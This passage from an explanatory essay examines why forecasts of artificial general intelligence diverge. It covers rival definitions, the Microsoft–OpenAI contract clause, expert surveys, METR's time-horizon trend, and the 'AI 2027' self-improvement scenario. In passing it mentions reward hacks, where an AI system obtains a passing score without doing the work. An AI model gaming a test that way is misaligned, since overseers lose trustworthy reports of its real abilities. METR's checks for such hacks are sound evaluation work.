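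Critics also dispute the claim that meaning can't be learned from text. They argue that part of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which a system can learn from text. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues gives this some support. They trained a small model on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal position, the model's next moves changed to match. So a system trained on sequences of symbols can build a model of what produced them, at least in a very simple world. Researchers can look inside language models to investigate how far they do this for the real world, which a test score alone can't show.

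McBurnett hopes the Riemann proof will convince people who still think AI is "just autocompleting like a spell check". It should, if they mean that such a system can't do difficult intellectual work. But Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of a speaker's intention, so a sceptic who uses their definition can accept every line of the proof and still deny that Claude meant any of it.

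## How the choice of definition changes the date

A forecast needs a definition that people could see being met, so arguments about whether a machine really understands anything don't yield a date. People have proposed many such definitions, and they differ so much that two forecasters who expect the same machines in the same years may give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

### From a rallying cry to a product claim

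Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. Few people used the phrase at the time, but it became popular some years later, after Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title.

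Goertzel's circle wanted a shared name for their work. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, that in the 1990s anyone who spoke of making machines that could really think risked being taken for "a nutcase". An earlier Scientific American article, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, quotes Melanie Mitchell explaining that the term "AGI" appealed to computer scientists who thought their field had become too focused on narrow projects such as Deep Blue. They wanted to return to the original goal of a broadly capable machine.

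Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work towards a machine that could do everything and those supposedly wasting their time on limited problems. She points out that work on many of those problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that game-playing programs made famous, is now a standard way to teach language models to reason.

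The term AGI was also less precise than it sounded. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The meaning of AGI has since drifted in two directions.

One change to the definition of AGI made it easier to meet, although enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of changing definitions to make them harder. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, predicted a machine that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later proposal, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell says that when machines kept struggling to handle objects, the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks. The term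 came to cover only mental tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

The other change made AGI harder to reach. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. He treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By his definition, AGI arrived with those models, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that it was already here.

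### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to measure. Economists could define "most" by jobs, hours or wages, and each would give a different result. The humans in the comparison might be average workers or good ones. The threshold also changes over time, because once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls and it makes up a smaller share of the economy's valuable work.

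In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale rather than a single threshold. They grade a system by how well it performs, from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and separately by whether it is narrow or general. A competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. They rated ChatGPT and Gemini "emerging AGI", the lowest general level. Morris told Scientific American that they chose to focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. They did not specify which tasks to test, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human level for comparison.

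*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors, is more specific. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a theory from psychology that divides human cognition into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and speed. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The co-authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who disagree about much else, so people from different camps can evidently agree on a definition. But a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and an employee with that profile would have to relearn the job every morning.

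The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", sets a much higher bar by requiring AI to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of this before 2028 at 35–65%. They also forecast a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which they define roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all expect this narrower milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

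The table adds a definition based on profit, which reportedly formed part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Definition | What it measures | What it leaves out | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Whether autonomous systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work; which people to compare with; how to weigh one job against another | No agreed measurement |
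| The reported profit test | Whether OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profit | Any direct measure of ability | No longer in force |
| Google DeepMind's levels | How well a system performs, and over how wide a range of tasks | Physical tasks; how the system works; which tasks to use as tests | Chatbots of 2023 rated "emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Physical skill; whether the system can hold down a job | GPT-5 at a little under 60% |
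| AI that beats top experts | Performance against the best specialists at virtually all cognitive tasks | Physical work; whether anyone adopts the system | 35–65% chance before 2028, according to Lifland and colleagues |

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, rejects the assumption behind all five. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine that does a thousand jobs after enormous training may be less intelligent than a child who learns a new game in ten minutes. Aguilera Briones says that Chollet's measure, DeepMind's levels and the Hendrycks test each measure a different quantity.

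### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Under its early agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to the most valuable technology through a decision that OpenAI made alone.

The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before on a financial test, under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. The test is workable in a contract, but profit is a strange measure of intelligence because it also depends on competition. An unremarkable product might pass if it had a monopoly, and a brilliant system might fail if equally good competitors drove prices down.

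In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but The Decoder reports that the AGI clause is gone.

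Two rich companies with good lawyers had tried a board's judgement, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel, before settling on calendar dates. That is fairly good evidence that AGI makes a poor contract term, but it is not evidence of how close AGI is. The switch to dates also reduced the consequences of using the word. A statement by OpenAI's president that AGI had arrived would have alarmed Microsoft's lawyers a year earlier, but had no such effect by September 2026.

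### Every task and every occupation

The largest measured effect of a definition on predicted dates comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reported two headline dates for what looks like the same event.

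In one survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence* by 2047 and of *full automation of labour* by 2116. The first means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second means that machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupations would be left. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it is 69 years later.

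AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked each respondent about either tasks or occupations, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. The question about tasks was answered by 1,714 people. Respondents also answered in one of two forms. Some gave the probability that the milestone would have arrived by each of a set of fixed years. Others gave the year in which they expected the probability to reach fixed levels, such as 50%. The two forms should give the same result, but people tend to give earlier dates when they have to name a year. The organisers then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The "median" of 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so it isn't the answer of any typical researcher.

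Respondents were assigned to the two questions at random, so a difference in expertise or temperament between the groups is very unlikely to explain the gap. The questions themselves must have caused most of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that the occupation question also requires economic deployment. That would account for a later date, but it doesn't fit the wording, because respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

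A more likely explanation is what the respondents had in mind when they answered. Those given the occupation question first considered particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. They were then thinking of a job they expected to be hard to automate when they estimated a date for *all* occupations. "Every task" doesn't bring such a specific example to mind. Respondents may have pictured a long list of separate exercises, each with a clear beginning and end, and overlooked the work of deciding which exercise to do next. If so, they did not take "every" literally, and the earlier date is for something less than the definition describes. But people are also bad at imagining how a familiar job might disappear, which would make the later date too late. The survey results don't show which group was closer to the truth.

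The 2022 survey of 738 researchers also found a gap, with dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, 104 years apart. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date by more than five times that amount.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* deals with the contradiction by treating the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and pooling the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The analyst was only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, but it does at least prevent enthusiasts from quoting 2047, and sceptics 2116, as the profession's considered opinion.

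AI Impacts repeated the survey at the end of 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so the dates have continued to move earlier. Earlier dates don't necessarily mean that the answers to the two questions are close together. Both dates also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and they were still 69 years apart. The researchers answered the latest survey before AI systems had done any of the mathematics that made the news in 2026.

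### Disagreements that survive a shared definition

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the dispute about timelines, but not all of it. They find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

Two forecasts from 2026 suggest that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's date as 2050, assuming it happens this century. Lifland and colleagues' definition is harder to meet in one obvious respect, because it requires AI to match the very best specialists, yet they give roughly even odds that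 this will happen before 2028. If only the definitions differed, Lifland and colleagues should have the later date. Some of the difference may come from the months between the two forecasts, but most of it must reflect different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

The same panel's forecasts also depend heavily on the definition. Its median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The panel expected expert performance in every office job two decades later. A reporter could honestly say these experts expected human-level AI in 2030 or in 2050, depending on which question the reporter took to define "human-level".

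### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it.

The AGI Society, which runs the research field's annual conference and journal, responded within a week by looking for tests that other people had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with a long list of these tests, including Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, a "robot student" test and an employment test devised by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. The only evidence the society could cite for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. It also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have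 proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The most striking result came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. An AI system has to explore unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions in words, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated Astra independently. The model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

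The two scores differ because different software connected the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard version works the same way for every company's model. The other version used an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, so the model could continue from its earlier thinking. People who take such a test remember what they were thinking, which is a good reason to regard 99.9% as the fairer comparison with human ability. The standard version is better for comparing companies, because it gives no model a connection designed around its maker's product. Quoting only one score therefore means choosing whether "the AI" is the model alone or the model together with software that preserves its reasoning.

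ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The number of actions matters because Chollet cares about efficiency, and a machine could solve a level inefficiently by trying everything. But ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI.

Chollet's record makes it hard to call this another case of the AI effect. When an OpenAI model did well on the first version of his test in December 2024, he said that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He stated this standard long before Astra, and no single test result can satisfy it. Its weakness is that it can never definitely confirm that AGI has arrived, because researchers who fail to find such a task this month may find one next month.

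Which of Astra's other scores matters most also depends on the definition. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line. Someone who thinks of intelligence as abstract reasoning will notice the first score, while someone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter should care more about the other two, since far more people earn a living by operating computers than by proving theorems. But none of these percentages shows by itself how Astra compares with people, because test designers can make a test as hard as they like.

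The society also noted confusion about which system the claims described. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but the claim was about Astra. People who combine the achievements of several systems may describe a general intelligence that no single system has.

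In his reply to Huang, Marcus cited a test of ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had set out earlier, with success on at least eight counting as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. He had committed himself to these tasks before Astra existed, and a reader could use them to prove him wrong, which was not possible with Huang's statement.

Other critics were less exact. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A machine that did everything an AI researcher can do, and did it faster, would meet most definitions of AGI, so his objection depends on the creative spark, which he proposed no way to measure. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, said that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human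 meets that standard. It describes superintelligence rather than AGI, which supports Agüera y Arcas's complaint that people have merged the two ideas.

### Settling the definition first

Aguilera Briones argues that the definition has to come before any verdict, because more evidence will not end the dispute without a shared rule for turning evidence into a judgement about generality. He proposes scoring each definition on how well it would serve as a public standard, then asking who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may revise it.

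He tried the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks test and Chollet's measure of learning did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence that machines were replacing workers. He acknowledges that he chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so somebody else might get different results. His evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in the ARC-AGI competition solved 24% of the private problems. Astra's results would at least reopen the verdict on Chollet's measure.

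A deeper objection is that people may never agree on a definition, however good the procedure. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called *essentially contested concepts*, such as art and democracy. People keep disagreeing about these concepts because calling something art or a democracy praises it as well as describing it. Some scientists would drop the term AGI altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who considers it "a very good marketing slogan", told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", since different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for instance, learn quickly but plan badly.

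People don't have to agree on the true meaning of AGI to have a usable measure of it, however. Economists still argue about what unemployment is and whom the official figure leaves out, but statistical offices publish their rules, and people can forecast the result. Legislators also need explicit rules for what counts as AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. A law that uses the term without defining it would leave companies and courts to decide what it means.

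Companies would train their systems to pass any official test of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Any fixed definition of AGI would need regular revision, and enthusiasts would see each revision as moving the goalposts.

Both camps are tempted to choose the definition that suits them. A company that wants to announce AGI can choose one its product already meets or, like Huang and Brockman, give none. A critic can always choose one that no machine yet meets. But anyone who announces that a milestone has been reached ought to be able to say what it was, while a critic who only asks for the definition doesn't have to supply one. A critic who asserts that AGI is decades away does have to define it. Sam Altman said in 2024 that AGI was no longer "a moment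 in time" and that people would probably not agree even on the year. That may well be true, but it fits poorly with his colleague's statement two years later that they were there.

A more modest proposal is to forecast particular abilities without settling what "AGI" means. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, and give two examples: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. The second would need its own rules, since "half of AI research" could mean half the hours, half the experiments or half the ideas, but that disagreement is much smaller than the one about AGI.

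## Why the same evidence convinces one camp and not the other

Two forecasters can use the same definition of AGI, read the same results and still expect it decades apart, without either having made a mistake. They may simply have started from different places. A *prior* is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and *Bayes' rule* gives the correct way to revise it. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

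new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that AGI is near at 1%, and an enthusiast puts it at 50%. Both then see a result that is ten times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. The enthusiast's odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, or about 91%. Both updated correctly and in the same direction, but they are now 82 percentage points apart instead of 49.

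More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring their estimates together. A second such result would take the sceptic to 50% and the enthusiast to 99%, and a third would take the sceptic to 91%. But this works only if the results are independent. When a new model sets records on ten benchmarks, all ten may reflect one improvement in its training. An enthusiast who counts every record as separate evidence will become certain much too quickly.

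People also disagree about how strongly a result favours either side. Someone who thinks the Riemann proof had a 50% chance of happening if AGI was near and a 5% chance otherwise should multiply their odds that AGI is near by ten. Marcus had already predicted that formal checking would help AI more in mathematics than elsewhere. If he agreed with the 50% but thought the proof had, say, a 40% chance even with AGI far away, he should multiply his odds by only 1.25, which would move someone from 50% to 56%.

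### Trend lines and broken promises

Enthusiasts often get their priors from trend lines. Vinge and Kurzweil both modelled their predictions on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 Vinge was surer that the singularity would come than of how, and thought the technical route did not matter. Ten years later he wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This method is attractive because it lets you read a date off a chart without knowing which invention will get you there, but it has gone wrong before. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

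Sceptics tend to start from past predictions that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither forecast came close to being true. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in a 1965 paper for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He noticed that programs kept succeeding on simple problems and then stalling on harder ones. He argued that people do not get by on explicit rules, so programs made of such rules would never acquire common sense.

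In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. His main technical complaint was about *combinatorial explosion*. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the possibilities they had to search multiplied with every added element. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities, and American agencies made cuts around the same time. Historians call such periods *AI winters*. Another began in the late 1980s, after companies spent heavily on *expert systems*, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from specialists. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unusual cases.

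This record justifies considerable distrust when people who build AI announce confident dates. It is weaker evidence about the machines of 2026. Dreyfus and Lighthill had specific objections to hand-written rules and exhaustive search, and researchers later avoided much of the difficulty by training networks on data. Simon based his forecasts on a few working programs, without a measured trend. And any forecast of a one-time event fails if its date passes before the event happens, even if the event is now close. Still, enthusiasts in every earlier boom also had reasons for thinking theirs was different.

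Williams bases the sceptics' prior on a more general claim, that crazy things rarely happen. The superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, so it should start with a low probability whatever one thinks of Simon. Enthusiasts can reply that each step towards recursive self-improvement only continues something that is already happening. That makes each step more believable, but all of them have to happen. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.

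The three non-technical issues that Fisher and Severini identified can all affect a prior. One is whether intelligence can exist outside biology. Anyone who is certain that it can't has a prior of zero for "real" machine intelligence, which no amount of evidence can raise. Bender points out that McCarthy and his colleagues only conjectured in their 1955 grant proposal that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and then proceeded as though it were true. That is a fair criticism of the proposal. But machines might be able to do useful work even if they can't simulate understanding, so a prior of zero for machine minds does not justify a prior of zero for machines that take most jobs.

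The two camps also disagree about how long a period to consider. Someone who starts in 2019 sees AI improve steadily and fast, while someone who starts in 1956 sees two booms, two winters and a third boom. Finally, they disagree about whether new ideas will keep outpacing new bottlenecks, though sometimes by less than it sounds. Kurzweil has said that he and his critic Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off.

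### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the trend line that enthusiasts now cite most. The line tracks the *time horizon*, METR's term for the length of task that AI systems can complete at a stated success rate.

METR first times people on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours, not two and a half.

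The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR checks for *reward hacks*, in which a system gets a passing score without doing the work, and fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR can find the 80% horizon from the same curve. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR first estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

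The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest, so it is also wrong to say that it could do exactly half of all two-hour tasks.

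In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time of AI models' task horizon at 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

At that rate, AI would handle very long tasks sooner than their length suggests. A year is twelve times as long as a month, or about 3.6 doublings. Going from month-long to year-long tasks would therefore take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, the recent pace, and 25 months if it doubles every seven, the older pace. Starting from one working week in November 2026, a year-long task is about 5.7 doublings away. AI would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028 at the recent pace and in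 early 2030 at the older one.

A sceptic who uses the slower trend delays the predicted arrival of AI that can do year-long tasks by less than two years. Anyone who expects AGI to be decades away must therefore think either that the trend will slow or that the time horizon measures something much narrower than the ability to do a job.

### Objections to the trend

Critics say METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is. Most involve software, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several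 orders of magnitude. It also warns that the people it times have no prior context for the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

Reliability is another common complaint, since few employers would keep a worker who failed half the time. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher ones to do the same. This is a reasonable answer about the speed of progress, but it doesn't help anyone who needs reliable work now. Reliability matters more where failures are hard to undo, as in surgery, than in programming, where someone can throw away a bad patch and run the agent again.

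The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Changing the suite and testing software raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made progress look faster. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

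At the recent pace, an error of 55% amounts to little more than two months of progress, so forecasts depend much more on whether the trend continues than on any one score. People still read a lot into single scores. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted GPT-5's results on the internet forum LessWrong, another user called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against AI 2027, because a curve from that scenario put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. But 25 minutes was also the best result so far, so an enthusiast could cite it as proof of progress.

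METR found that an exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

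Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, has a more worrying objection for enthusiasts. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. (The estimates are not direct METR measurements. They convert each model's score on an index of many benchmarks into a time horizon.)

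A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace. If the gap stayed the same size, it would do little more than delay the enthusiasts' dates by that long. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period to base this on, but if the pattern lasts, METR's trend will be a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

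### Test scores and ordinary use

Enthusiasts tend to cite test scores, while sceptics tend to cite AI systems' failures at practical tasks. Both can be accurate, because AI's abilities are uneven, or "jagged", compared with a person's. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, so models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming. Many ordinary tasks are hard because they depend on context the model lacks. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, gives the example of asking a model to follow up with a colleague on an earlier discussion. The model can write an excellent email, but it doesn't know what the two of them discussed.

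METR's November update included some work that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of benchmarks.

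In 2024, as Fisher and Severini note, Acemoglu argued that where nobody has good information about the desired outcome, AI will mostly learn by copying people and so will not outperform them. His argument has held up better for judgement than for mathematics, where models can learn from checked answers instead of human examples. But the gap in judgement may not last, since companies have a strong incentive to find ways to train models' judgement.

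Enthusiasts often answer stories about AI's failures by saying that the critic used an old or free model. That explains many everyday impressions, but not the results from METR and Epoch, which come from some of the best models of late 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a leading model from a year ago could manage tasks only about an eighth as long as those today's best can handle. Someone who caught a free chatbot in an absurd mistake in 2025 may have judged it correctly but still be badly wrong about current systems.

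Even people who pay for the best available model may have an outdated view of what AI can do. Lee and Thompson point out that companies are using their most capable models internally, so the public doesn't know what those models can do. Sceptics can't test them, and enthusiasts who cite them are asking others to trust a company's claims. A mathematical proof is an exception, because anyone with the right software can check it without access to the model that found it.

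### Developers who thought they were faster

Personal experience is unreliable evidence, even for experts. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed.

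The slowdown that sceptics still cite applied to the models of early 2025, and to people who knew their own code so well that an assistant had little to add. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models probably do speed developers up substantially, but METR could no longer say by how much. AI had become so popular that some developers refused to take part, or withheld the tasks they most expected AI to speed up, since the trial might make them do those tasks without it. The data therefore left out many of the cases where AI helps most, and likely understated the speed-up. Many developers were also running several agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was no longer a reliable measure.

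One way round this is to give everybody AI and vary which model they get. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large difference between two models, but it comes from a single task with measurable results, the kind that suits AI best.

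Counting code gives much bigger numbers. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company admits that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. An October 2026 study found that AI had led to more code but not more finished software. Some of the extra code may not be good enough to use. METR reported in March that software project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

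Besides writing code, developers have to decide what to build, review the code, make it work with the rest of the system and fix what breaks. If writing code was never the slowest part of the job, an AI that writes it eight times faster will mostly leave more work waiting on the slower parts. Enthusiasts expect AI to take over those parts too.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. By March 2027 it has a system that programs better than any human, and it runs 200,000 copies at once. Progress in training methods speeds up only fourfold, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips for all the experiments the copies could run. But that is enough to produce a successor with good research judgement, which improves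 its own successor faster still. By the autumn OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress every week, and it has superintelligence by the end of 2027.

The argument depends only on AI being good at programming and AI research, and models have improved fastest at programming. A system with uneven abilities, such as one that can't follow up with a colleague, might still design a system with fewer weaknesses.

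METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a direct test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

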